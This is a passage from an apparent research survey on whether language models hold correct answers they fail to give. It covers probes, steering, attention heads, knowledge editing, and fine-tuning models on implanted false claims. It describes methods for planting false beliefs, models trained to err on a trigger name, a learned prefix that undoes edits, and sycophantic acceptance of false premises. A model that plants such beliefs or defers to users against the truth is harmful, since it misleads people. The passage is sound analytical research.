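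Park and colleagues conclude that many errors come from a misalignment between what a model encodes and what it predicts. In both models, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular in late layers. In Llama, the gap between the probe's answers and the model's was larger on benchmarks where the angle between the directions was larger. The pattern was weaker in Qwen and not statistically significant.

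The gains do not show that the knowledge came from the model, because the knowledge probe learned from labelled answers to similar questions. KAPPA makes the output follow the probe, so a probe trained to predict a wrong option would have pushed the model towards that option. On the BBQ questions, "undetermined" is right about half the time, but Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe can gain a lot there by learning to choose "undetermined" more often, much as moving a threshold corrected the bias towards YES.

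On the tests closest to factual recall, the knowledge probe and the model were almost equally accurate. Their accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points on science and social-science exam questions and on questions about medical research. On humanities questions, the probe was at most 3 to 4 points better. When the model has to choose from visible options, its answer already seems to use nearly all the information about ordinary facts that a linear probe can find.

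KAPPA also transferred poorly between most datasets, though it did better between some related ones. For example, using the TruthfulQA probes on the questions about age raised agreement between the output and the knowledge probe by 5.7 points. When Qwen wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA questions, KAPPA raised accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

On GSM8K, Qwen answered 47.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and its knowledge probe was correct on 50.3%. But when Qwen wrote out its answers without KAPPA, it got 91.6% right. The probe therefore accounted for little of the gap between Qwen's multiple-choice and written accuracy, and Qwen needed further computation to produce the remaining correct answers.

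### Detecting an error without being able to correct it

An accurate probe does not guarantee a useful edit. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's written solution to a competition mathematics problem would end in a wrong answer. On Qwen2.5 3B, it had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the confidence that the model stated. The researchers then tried to use this signal to improve the answers of the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models:

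- **Removing the error direction from the hidden states.** Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points. At the highest strength, it fell by 6 points in the smaller model.
- **Choosing among 12 solutions.** In the smaller model, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice, 75% for the most frequent answer and 88% for a perfect choice.
- **Asking for a second attempt.** Retrying every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points. Retrying only the problems that the model had actually got wrong raised it by 1 point.
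- **Copying states from a correct solution to the same problem.** Full replacement lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal mixture of the two states lowered it to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but one result does not quite fit that conclusion. When they subtracted the error direction on problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved only some of the time, accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. The percentages reported for this test are all consistent with a set of 15 problems, so the model may have solved only two more.

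The failed edits are also weak evidence that the signal has no influence. Two solutions to one problem use different words in a different order, so a state copied from one may make no sense at the same position in the other. If the edit destroys the text, we learn little about what the original state was doing. The second experiment is more informative. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 across problems helped little in choosing among solutions to the same problem, so much of its accuracy probably came from recognising hard problems, which does not identify the right answer to any of them.

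### Influence without a readable answer

Conversely, an edit can bring out an answer that the tested readers could not find. Nadaf used function vectors, each of which represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. To make one, he took the average hidden state at the end of prompts with 15 correct worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without examples. He then added the vector to new prompts without examples.

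The same vector goes into the prompts about Australia and France, so it cannot supply both "Canberra" and "Paris". This makes it better evidence than the edit to the final hidden state that the facts come from the model. Some of the prompts were as terse as "capital(Australia) =", so the unedited model may lack a clear indication of the task rather than access to the fact.

In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time. Without the vector, the right capital was among the logit lens's top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer, and a simplified tuned lens did no better. Across 12 tasks and six models, steering and the logit lens both exceeded a 10% success rate in 58 of the 72 combinations, only steering did in ten, only the logit lens did in three, and neither did in one.

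Nadaf then trained small nonlinear probes, along with control probes trained on shuffled labels. He found some information with the nonlinear probes in five of the ten combinations where only steering had worked. For capitals in Llama, one of these five, the right capital was among the probe's top ten for 39.6% of prompts, 27 percentage points more than for the control. He couldn't decode the other five combinations with any reader he tried.

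Three of those five combinations concern the colours of objects, where the test could hardly have succeeded. Common colours are so few that the control probes already had the right one in their top ten 88% to 99% of the time. The other two combinations, first letters in Llama and synonyms in Mistral, are a small basis for a general claim.

The measurements also differ in a way that may exaggerate the gap. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the generated text, usually up to five tokens, while the logit lens test checked only for the answer's first token at a single position. Even with the vector added, the right capital was in the lens's top ten for at most 7.8% of Llama prompts. But at the final layer, the lens is the same as the model's own output, so if a model starts its answer with the right capital, that token must rank first there. Unless the 7.8% leaves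 out the final layer, many successful answers must have begun with a different token from the one the test checked for.

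## Prompts that shift a model from the right answer to a wrong one

Most of the experiments so far start from a wrong answer and look for a right one inside the network, so they first have to establish that the weights hold the fact. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a question that the model answers correctly, adding text that favours a wrong answer, and tracing what changes inside the network. The added text can consist of false worked examples, as described earlier. It can also contradict the fact outright, state a user's mistaken opinion, or set a task that assumes a falsehood.

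A correct answer to the plain question is again better evidence that the network's weights store the fact than that the network retrieves it when given the misleading prompt. With that prompt, the network may no longer retrieve the fact.

### "The capital of Poland is London"

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia and GPT-2 models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They paired each country with every other country's capital, making 62,992 prompts. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the memorized capital 43% of the time and the stated one 26% of the time. It gave the memorized capital more often when the country or the stated city was common in the training text.

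To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers applied the output map to each head's output and compared how much the head added to the logits of "Warsaw" and "London". They then took one head that favoured remembered capitals and multiplied its output by −0.7. Stated answers rose to 86.2% and remembered answers fell to 4%.

A factor of −0.7 reverses the head's effect, whereas a factor of zero would have switched the head off. If the head normally adds 2 to Warsaw's margin over London, it now subtracts 1.4. The experiment therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but it exaggerates how much the answer normally depends on the head. The opposite change was much harder to produce, as amplifying the head raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%.

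The head's weights mostly promote geographical words, so it does not seem to be a general switch between memory and text. When Yu and colleagues tested the same edit on a broader set of facts, such as which company makes a product, the model gave fewer answers from memory, fewer from the text, and more invalid ones.

### Raising "Apple" or lowering "Google"

A head can favour the right answer by raising that answer's logit or by lowering the wrong answer's. Yu and colleagues selected heads by the difference between the two logits, which cannot separate these cases. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examined each logit separately. It used 10,000 facts that the smallest GPT-2 model normally completes correctly, and put a false statement before each one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". With the false statement added, the model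 preferred the false answer 96% of the time.

The logits of both answers rose through the layers, from below 1 to around 15, and the stated answer's logit was higher after the fifth layer. As with Canberra in the earlier table, the logit for "Apple" rose, but less than the stated answer's.

Two late heads accounted for about 70% of the total push towards the fact. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, much like the head that lowers the repeated name in the sentence about Mary and John. They did not raise the logit of "Apple". Removing both heads cut factual answers from 4.1% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised factual answers to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised factual answers from 30% to 50%.

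This is some of the best evidence that a misled model still retrieves the right answer. The edit acts on the false answer and contains nothing about Apple, so "Apple" can only come first afterwards if it was already close behind. The two heads are also in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers, which leaves little computation for retrieving the fact after them. By contrast, in the ordinary errors that Ruscio and Thompson studied, adjusting the rival token rarely made the right token come first. The comparison is rough because the two edits differ, but it suggests that the right answer is ranked second more often when a prompt has misled the model than when the model makes an ordinary error.

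However, "Google" may not be a mistake here. The prompt begins with "Redefine", and a person who followed that instruction might well answer "Google" too.

### Removing heads in eight models

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used prompts like the one about Poland but kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement. In the later layers they found "memory heads", which favour the remembered answer, and "context heads", which favour the stated one. They then set the outputs of selected heads to zero. The table gives the results for capitals, as percentages of answers:

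| Model | Remembered answer, unedited | Remembered answer, context heads removed | Stated answer, unedited | Stated answer, memory heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 | 93.3 | 62.5 | 99.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| Average of eight models | 49.7 | 93.7 | 50.3 | 88.8 |

Removing several attention heads restored the remembered answer far more reliably than amplifying a single head. By contrast, when the prompt told GPT-2 XL to answer from memory, remembered answers fell from 59.2% to 12.5%.

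The heads that Jin and colleagues found on capitals also worked on other relations, though unevenly. Remembered answers about official languages rose from 18.8% to 73.7% in Llama 2 7B, while answers about which country a place is in rose only from 37.2% to 50.9% in GPT-2 XL. These relations are all geographical, so these experiments did not test the limit that Yu and colleagues ran into. Jin and colleagues also ran one broader test, on general questions with retrieved passages. Removing heads that hindered the use of the passages improved recall by an average of 6.2%.

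This experiment is weaker evidence of hidden answers than the one with "Apple" and "Google". Without the model's context heads, the false sentence may hardly affect it. The model would then be answering the plain question again, which the researchers already knew it could do.

### Do the heads keep their roles?

Later work casts doubt on whether "memory heads" and "context heads" have the fixed jobs their names suggest. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), which covers 11 datasets and six model architectures, reports that a component's role is "not exclusive", meaning that it can contribute to both kinds of answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) says that this line of work also found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so editing a single head may not steer a model reliably. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes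 "entrainment heads" that process information from the prompt even when nothing in it contradicts the model's memory. Some context heads may therefore be general copying heads that happen to copy a false capital.

Fouilhé and colleagues did not test individual heads themselves, but they repeated the experiment with capitals on 31 models, including Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and the Ministral-3 family. With the logit lens, the remembered and stated answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network, in every family. Which of the two won depended heavily on details that have nothing to do with the fact:

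- **The wording of the question.** Changing only the wording shifted the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. One such pair was the usual question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", both given to Qwen3-14B.
- **Irrelevant text.** A passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised stated answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B. In other families it often had the opposite effect, lowering them by up to 28 points in Qwen3 and 39 points in Ministral-3.
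- **Later training.** Training to follow instructions raised remembered capitals by 41 points in Ministral-3, while the equivalent training lowered them by 10 points in Qwen3.

A model thus does not consistently favor memory or text, and results from one prompt format may not hold for others. This includes the results of the head experiments, each of which relied mainly on one format.

### Ignorance, error and doing as asked

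A model that repeats a false statement from its prompt may be unable to give the correct answer even without that statement. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this by asking the same questions without the false statement. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so when they repeat a false author, it does not replace a correct answer they could recall. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 85% of the time without the false statement, so most of their changed answers do replace facts they can recall.

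Yu and colleagues did not filter their questions in this way. They found that models switch to a wrong answer more easily for rarely mentioned countries, which may be partly because the models never knew some of those capitals.

Users often want a model to depart from a fact it learned in training. Argentina's footballers were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. If a user mentions that result to a model trained before the match, the model should answer from the prompt rather than its weights. The share of answers that match the one stated in the prompt is therefore not an error rate. A better test of error is a prompt containing a mistake that the user would presumably want to know about.

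### A Tesla launched in 2008

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put a user's approval ahead of accuracy, for example by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies link sycophancy to training on human feedback, and that recent work has split it into several directions in the hidden states, which researchers can steer independently. If so, no single internal mechanism makes a model agree. A user's opinion can also be prominent in the hidden states whether or not the model adopts it, as when the CCS probes learned to predict Alice's view of a film review.

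The researchers themselves studied a more ordinary situation, in which the user expresses no opinion but sets a task that contains a false claim. When they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to describe the features of the Tesla Model S "when it first launched in 2008", it pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. They then added that the text was for a literature review, asked for a particular format, and told the model to keep to exactly what they had outlined. The model wrote about the car's debut in 2008 as if the date were right.

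They tested eight models on 300 false claims of this kind, such as wrong dates, wrong attributions and invented events. Each claim appeared once alone and in up to ten versions with task instructions. A claim counted as "suppressed" if the model corrected it when it stood alone but fully accepted it in at least one of the other versions. In a separate test, the researchers combined all the types of instruction and measured how often models fully accepted the claims. For five of the models, the results were:

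| Model | Corrected alone (% of claims) | Suppressed in at least one version (% of those corrected alone) | Accepted with combined instructions (% of claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 89.6 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 82.9 | 58.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 81.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 31.0 | 4.0 |

The middle column is the paper's headline result, and its scoring rule makes high figures likely. A model that accepted a false claim in a random 20% of prompts would have an 89% chance of accepting it at least once in ten attempts. The last column better shows how often a single request goes wrong, and it is still high for most of these models.

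Many of the prompts also discouraged corrections. Describing the user's background raised acceptance by only 0.4 percentage points on average, whereas a mild instruction not to add anything raised it by 10.1. In GPT-5.1, acceptance was 18% with a mild instruction, 61% when the prompt also said there was no need to verify the basics, and 90% when it asked for the claim as fact, without caveats. With the last prompt, the model is following an explicit request, much as it is after "Redefine". Lack of space does not explain the results, at least in Gemini 3 Flash, which accepted 29% of the claims with a limit of 50 words and 40% with a limit of 3,000, but only 15% with no limit.

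It is also unclear how many of these cases involve a stored fact. If a question assumes a merger that never happened, a model can object because it has no record of the merger, without holding any fact that contradicts it. Of the 134 claims that Chen and colleagues used to study the internals of Qwen3.5-9B, 55 were entirely invented.

### Did the network register the error?

Chen and colleagues argue that the model registers the false claim internally but fails to act on it. For each of the 134 claims, they compared a run in which Qwen3.5-9B corrected the claim with one in which it accepted it. At the tokens of the claim, the hidden states in the two runs had a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Two measures of the model's surprise at each claim also correlated between the runs, at 0.96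 and 0.90.

The similarity between the hidden states at the claim is much less informative than it looks, because attention only brings in information from earlier tokens. In the published examples, a short sentence about the user comes before the claim, but the instructions about format and scope come after it, so they cannot affect those states. The states would be nearly identical even if the instructions stopped the model from checking the claim at all.

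A cosine similarity of 0.99 can also hide an important difference. Suppose all hidden states share a component of length 100, and information about truth is in another component of length 10. If the second component pointed in perpendicular directions in the two runs, the cosine similarity would still be 100² / (100² + 10²), or 0.99. The natural comparison would be with a true version of the claim. If the sentence with "2012" also had a similarity of 0.99 to the one with "2008", the measure could not show whether the model had detected the error.

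The results on surprise have a similar weakness. Rare names and odd phrases make some claims more surprising in both runs, whether or not the claims are false. A correlation also doesn't measure the overall level, so it would stay the same if the task instructions halved the model's surprise at every claim.

These results suggest that the model encodes the claim in much the same way in both runs, so the information it needs from those tokens to correct the claim is probably still available. But the model may judge the claim only at later positions. Kumaran and colleagues found that most of Gemma 3 27B's ability to detect its own errors depended on the line break just after the answer. In Chen and colleagues' prompts, the positions after the claim are where the two runs differ. A stronger test would train a probe at those positions to separate true claims from false ones, then apply it to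 the runs in which the model accepted a false claim.

The researchers also found that the hidden states at the last token of the two prompts overlapped in early layers and separated in the middle ones. They interpret the separation as the point that determines whether the model corrects or complies. But one prompt ends with the claim and the other with instructions about format, so the states would probably separate even if the model gave the same response to both. Using only prompts with instructions, and comparing those that led to a correction with those that did not, would remove this difference.

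Their last piece of evidence is the last token's attention to the claim. When the prompt included instructions, this attention was only about 0.6 times as high in early layers, but 2 to 2.3 times as high in late layers. The late increase may partly come from measuring attention relative to the average token in the prompt. When the claim makes up nearly the whole prompt, its tokens cannot receive much more attention than average, but when it makes up a quarter of the prompt, they can receive up to four times the average. This would not explain the early drop, which fits the idea that the instructions draw attention away from the claim.

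### Bringing back the correction

Editing the model's hidden states provides better evidence that it can still make the correction. Using 30 separate pairs of prompts, Chen and colleagues took the average last-token state without task instructions and subtracted the average with them. They added the resulting direction at layer 11 while the model wrote its response. Qwen3.5-9B then challenged 58.2% of the 134 claims it had previously accepted. When told to check facts, it challenged 20.5%. In a smaller test on 20 claims, adding the direction led the model to correct 50%, compared with 10% for a random direction.

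The direction is the same for every prompt, so it cannot contain the year 2012. But the model did not always have to supply the right fact. The grader also accepted a statement that an event never happened, and for this model the researchers counted partial doubt as a success. As with "Sydney", rejecting a claim is easier than replacing it. The test also contained only false claims, so an edit that made the model object to everything would have scored well. The edit also lowered accuracy on a sample of difficult exam questions from 77.6% to 61.0%.

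A second edit depends more on the prompt's content. It takes the tokens that gain the most attention between early and late layers, usually those of the claim, and adds their average hidden state to the last token position near the end of the network. With this edit, Qwen challenged 43.0% of claims that gave a wrong detail about something real, but only 14.5% of claims about invented events. The researchers suggest that the signal is weaker when the model has no stored fact that conflicts with the claim. If so, wrong details about real things are more likely to involve facts that the model holds but fails to express.

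### Which right answers survive a change of prompt?

Misleading text can make a model lose a right answer, but sometimes a different format or language is enough. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether hidden states can indicate which right answers are fragile. They gave 16 models 2,592 factual questions and 1,819 mathematical problems, both in their original form and with changes to the wording, format, context or language. One model changed its answer for the country of Acolman Municipality from Mexico to Pakistan when the context changed.

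For each version of a question, the researchers took the hidden states just before the answer, from the last quarter of the layers. A change of language moves the states of all questions in a similar way, so they first removed this shared shift. They then measured how far each question's state still was from its original position:

stability = 1 / (1 + *D*)

Here *D* is the remaining distance divided by the typical distance between two different questions of the same kind. A stability of 0.5 means that a question has moved as far from its original position as two such questions typically are from each other. Qwen2.5-7B's average stability for facts was 0.41, which corresponds to a *D* of roughly 1.5. The measure therefore seems to reflect much besides which fact the question is about.

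Shi and colleagues tested whether stability predicts accuracy, using questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. They measured stability on three types of change and accuracy on the fourth, repeating the test so that each type was used once to measure accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, answers with high stability remained right 83.8% of the time, compared with 66.3% for those with low stability. The other models they compared showed the same pattern.

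The difference does not show that stability helps a model keep the right answer, because well-known facts may be both more stable and easier to recall however the prompt is worded. Late hidden states also largely determine the next token, so a change of wording that alters the answer will also change the state. The stability score may therefore partly measure the model's inconsistency.

Most of the information useful for predicting later failures was again available from the outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor that used only output features had an AUC of 0.715. Adding the stability score raised it to 0.717, and adding a second measure, of whether questions of the same kind keep their relative positions, raised it to 0.733. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the two measures together raised the AUC from 0.599 to 0.615.

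The researchers point out that a model can represent a false association as consistently as a true one, so stability is not a sign of truth. Stability also does not always grow with accuracy. Between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1%, while average stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

The researchers also used activation patching to copy the last token's hidden state from the original question into a changed version. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the state came from another question of the same kind. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the network, the rates were 38% and 36%, so the last position apparently does not yet contain much about the particular answer at that depth. The late patches may simply copy a nearly finished answer, as in Ruscio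 and Thompson's experiment with question formats.

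## Models trained on both a true and a false answer

A misleading prompt supplies a false answer that conflicts with whatever the weights hold. Researchers can also put both answers into the weights by training one model on a true answer and a false one. They then know that the network has learned both, without having to infer this from a probe or a lucky answer under another prompt. They can also choose how plausible the false answer is and when the model should give it. The open questions are whether the true answer survives this training and whether the network still computes it while giving the false one.

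### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it names Bob. They did this separately for 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which produced 96 models. For example, when asked whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, the model should answer yes for Bob if the city lies east of Greenwich. It should therefore answer yes for Sydney when the prompt names Bob and no when it names Alice.

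The researchers trained linear probes to predict the right answer in Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts the right answer is also the model's answer, so a probe could learn to read either one. In Bob's prompts, where the two differ, probes on the middle layers mostly still predicted the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's answer.

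To put a number on this, the researchers compared each probe with a floor and a ceiling:

share of gap recovered = (AUC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. The researchers chose the layer using only Alice's prompts, so results on Bob's prompts did not influence the choice.

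A harder test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. Harder questions involved, for example, smaller cities or larger numbers. The best probes had an AUC of 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. This percentage was higher when the original model was more capable.

Some of this success comes from how the questions were designed. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is exactly one too high, so the model needs the true sum to answer as Bob. The name also comes after the sum in these prompts, so it cannot affect how the network processes the numbers. The set on whether one sentence implies another is a better test, because the name comes first and Bob's rule depends only on words such as "not". The model could answer as Bob without judging the implication, yet the best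 probes still recovered 86% of the gap.

The sets closest to factual recall are among the least informative. In the set on regional capitals, Bob accepts the most populous city as the capital, much like naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. Fine-tuning hardly taught the models this mistake, so the floor (0.89) was almost as high as the ceiling (0.93), and the share of the gap recovered means little. The same happened with questions about who wrote a book. On science exam questions, the best probes recovered only 40% of the gap.

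The share also varied with the training method. It was 76% after a light form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change, and 69% after full fine-tuning. In the one model tested with more varied prompts, the average over all types of probe fell from 63% to 41%.

A network can still encode the correct answer when it outputs a false one. A probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts had an AUC of 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. They could also detect Bob's prompts without any examples of his mistakes by looking for unusual patterns in the probes' scores across layers, with an average AUC of up to 0.95. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that such detectors still worked well on arithmetic but gave inconsistent results on other tasks, and did worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on the less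 capable Mistral 7B.

### Sums with wrong answers

Bob's name indicates when to expect a mistake. Errors in ordinary training data have no such label, so training small networks on partly wrong answers resembles ordinary training more closely in that respect.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks to add as if on a clock with 97 hours, where 90 + 10 gives 3. They replaced some of the training answers, 35% in one set-up, with random numbers. The networks memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly 100% of new sums right.

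Different neurons did the two jobs. In neurons that compute the rule, the weights rise and fall like a wave across the numbers from 0 to 96. The researchers split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and measured how concentrated they were:

inverse participation ratio = sum of (strength of each wave)⁴ / (sum of (strength of each wave)²)²

The ratio is 1 if a single frequency has all the strength, and 1/97 if all frequencies share it equally. Removing the neurons with the lowest ratios destroyed the memorised wrong answers but left accuracy on new sums high. Removing those with the highest ratios did the reverse.

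Common training techniques could also remove the wrong answers. Networks trained with a penalty on large weights, or with random neurons switched off, first memorised the false answers to the corrupted sums but later gave the true ones, although they had been trained only on the false answers to those sums. A third technique, batch normalisation, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their output.

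Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found less separation in small language models. They trained a four-layer model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the right answer to nearly all the sums it had been shown with wrong answers. It began to give those wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps.

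The hidden states still contained information about the right answers. In the trained model, the logit lens at the second-to-last layer gave the right first digit for about half of the corrupted sums, well above the 22% or so expected from always guessing the most common first digit. It gave the memorised wrong digit for about 10%. At the last layer, it gave the right digit for about 0% of these sums and the memorised wrong digit for about 100%. This is a much clearer case of late suppression than the letter-counting study described earlier, because the researchers know that the model could produce the right answer before it memorised the wrong one.

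The wrong answers also depended on the computation of the right ones. In another task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, it has to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the hidden states, both the correct answers and the memorised wrong names became less likely, even though the model could memorise a wrong name without identifying Drew.

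A network that has learned to add can work out 3012 + 2473 without having seen that sum, but a network can't work out that Australia's capital is Canberra from knowing other capitals. So although these experiments show that a network can compute a right answer and override it, they don't show that a stored fact survives when the network is trained to give a different answer.

Networks trained on such data may also favour the truth only because it is consistent. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), an 86-million-parameter model trained on contradictory data assigned 59% of the probability to the correct completion and spread the rest over all the errors the data could contain. When the errors all followed one coherent false rule, training did not filter them out at any model size.

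### What an edit leaves behind

Knowledge editing makes a small, calculated change directly to selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question, ideally without affecting anything else. Because the change is small, much of the old fact could still be in the edited weights.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, found traces of edited-out facts in intermediate hidden states. The old answer was among 20 candidates drawn from those states 38% of the time, though 20 candidates is a lenient test when there are few possible answers, as with countries. An editing method that also targeted the intermediate states reduced the figure to 2.4%, but no single defence worked against every way of recovering the facts.

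Edited models can also return to the old answer in ordinary text. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Llama 3 model edited to name Donald Trump as US president. The model named Trump when asked directly, but named Joe Biden when the prompt first asked whether Biden was president. With AlphaEdit, a recent editing method, every edit passed the standard test. The model still reverted in 73% of test cases when a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came first, and in 35% when a question mentioned the old answer.

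The researchers built the test from cases prone to this failure, so the rates for all edits would be lower. More seriously, all these prompts contain the old answer, and models tend to copy from the prompt. Xie and colleagues trace the reversions to attention heads in later layers, where earlier studies also found heads that copy false capitals. They argue that the weights of these heads encode the old facts. Prompts that mention a third politician would help show how much of the effect is copying.

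Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, avoided this problem. They used 1,000 edited facts to learn a single prefix that brings back old answers, then placed it before prompts about 1,000 other edited facts. With the prefix and no change to the weights, the model's top prediction matched its prediction before the edit for 80% of these facts, averaged over three models and five editing methods. A prefix made of ordinary text recovered 49%. The learned prefix is the same for every fact, so it cannot contain the answers, which must come from the edited weights. This is the best evidence here that editing mostly hides a fact instead of erasing it, although they tested only the next token.

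### Cakes baked at 450°F

Training on documents changes a model more thoroughly than an edit does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting false claims in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. For the fine-tuning, a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take the claim for granted. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these texts, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

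The 24 claims ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. One gave the usual temperature for baking cakes as 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether each claim affected related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it survived a challenge, such as a four-turn debate with another model.

AlphaEdit did badly on related tasks and failed under pressure. The system prompt worked on related tasks, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. Claims implanted with documents usually passed both tests unless they were blatantly false. In a test on Qwen3-32B, longer thinking (up to 1,200 tokens) did not bring back the truth either. In one example, the model mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. In the WikiProfile results, by contrast, thinking recovered many facts that models had failed to recall.

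Models came closest to holding both a true and a false answer when they were trained on blatant falsehoods. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

After models were trained on the documents, a standard truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. This result differed from that of the Alice and Bob experiment, possibly because the models in that experiment also had to keep giving correct answers for Alice, whereas training on the synthetic documents did not reward keeping the truth. But a system prompt reversed the same kind of probe's classifications without changing any weights, so a probe that classifies a falsehood as true does not prove that the model has lost the true fact.

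Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 true facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe to pick out the false claims, always testing it on a topic left out of its training. It detected most of them, missing only highly plausible ones: all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The probe could have detected false claims even if the model had not retained the truth, because the synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

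Other experiments found shallower effects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to adopt whatever facts the prompt lists, but under repeated challenge the models abandoned these facts more easily than facts implanted with documents. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false content, and the models then gave the false answer to 96% to 100% of direct questions. But in a game where a model's factual answers determined which card it chose, false choices were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more frequent than after matching truthful training. Testing with direct questions alone can overstate how far a taught falsehood has spread. Variety in the training text may explain part of the difference, since Slocum and colleagues found that diverse documents were important for spreading a claim to related tasks.

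### Bergadena is in Greece

A model can also start giving false answers without any false training text. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on true facts that it had apparently never learned. The model learned these much more slowly than facts it already knew, and as it learned them, it began to get other facts wrong. When all the training examples were new facts, accuracy on facts the model had always answered correctly before fine-tuning was 95.6% if training stopped early, but 55.8% if training continued until the model had learned them all.

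A simple formula described the accuracy on the full test well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of training examples that are known and fitted) − 8.3 × (share that are new and fitted)

Fitting only known facts would thus give about 44%, and fitting only new facts would give about 29%.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied why models become less accurate on old facts when they learn new ones. In their main experiment, accuracy on old facts fell by about 15 percentage points. Adding a penalty for changes in the model's output probabilities reduced the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Lack of space in the network was an unlikely cause, because the loss depended heavily on what the new facts were about. Learning a million facts about places with random identifiers for names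 lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, whereas learning a million about places with invented names that resemble real ones, such as "Bergadena", lowered it by 39.

With 10,000 new facts, the loss followed the similarity between the hidden states for the new names and those for real cities:

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
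| Mixed city names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Mixed city names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Mixed city names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The researchers explain this with a simple model of memory, in which learning a fact about one place also changes the logits for similar places:

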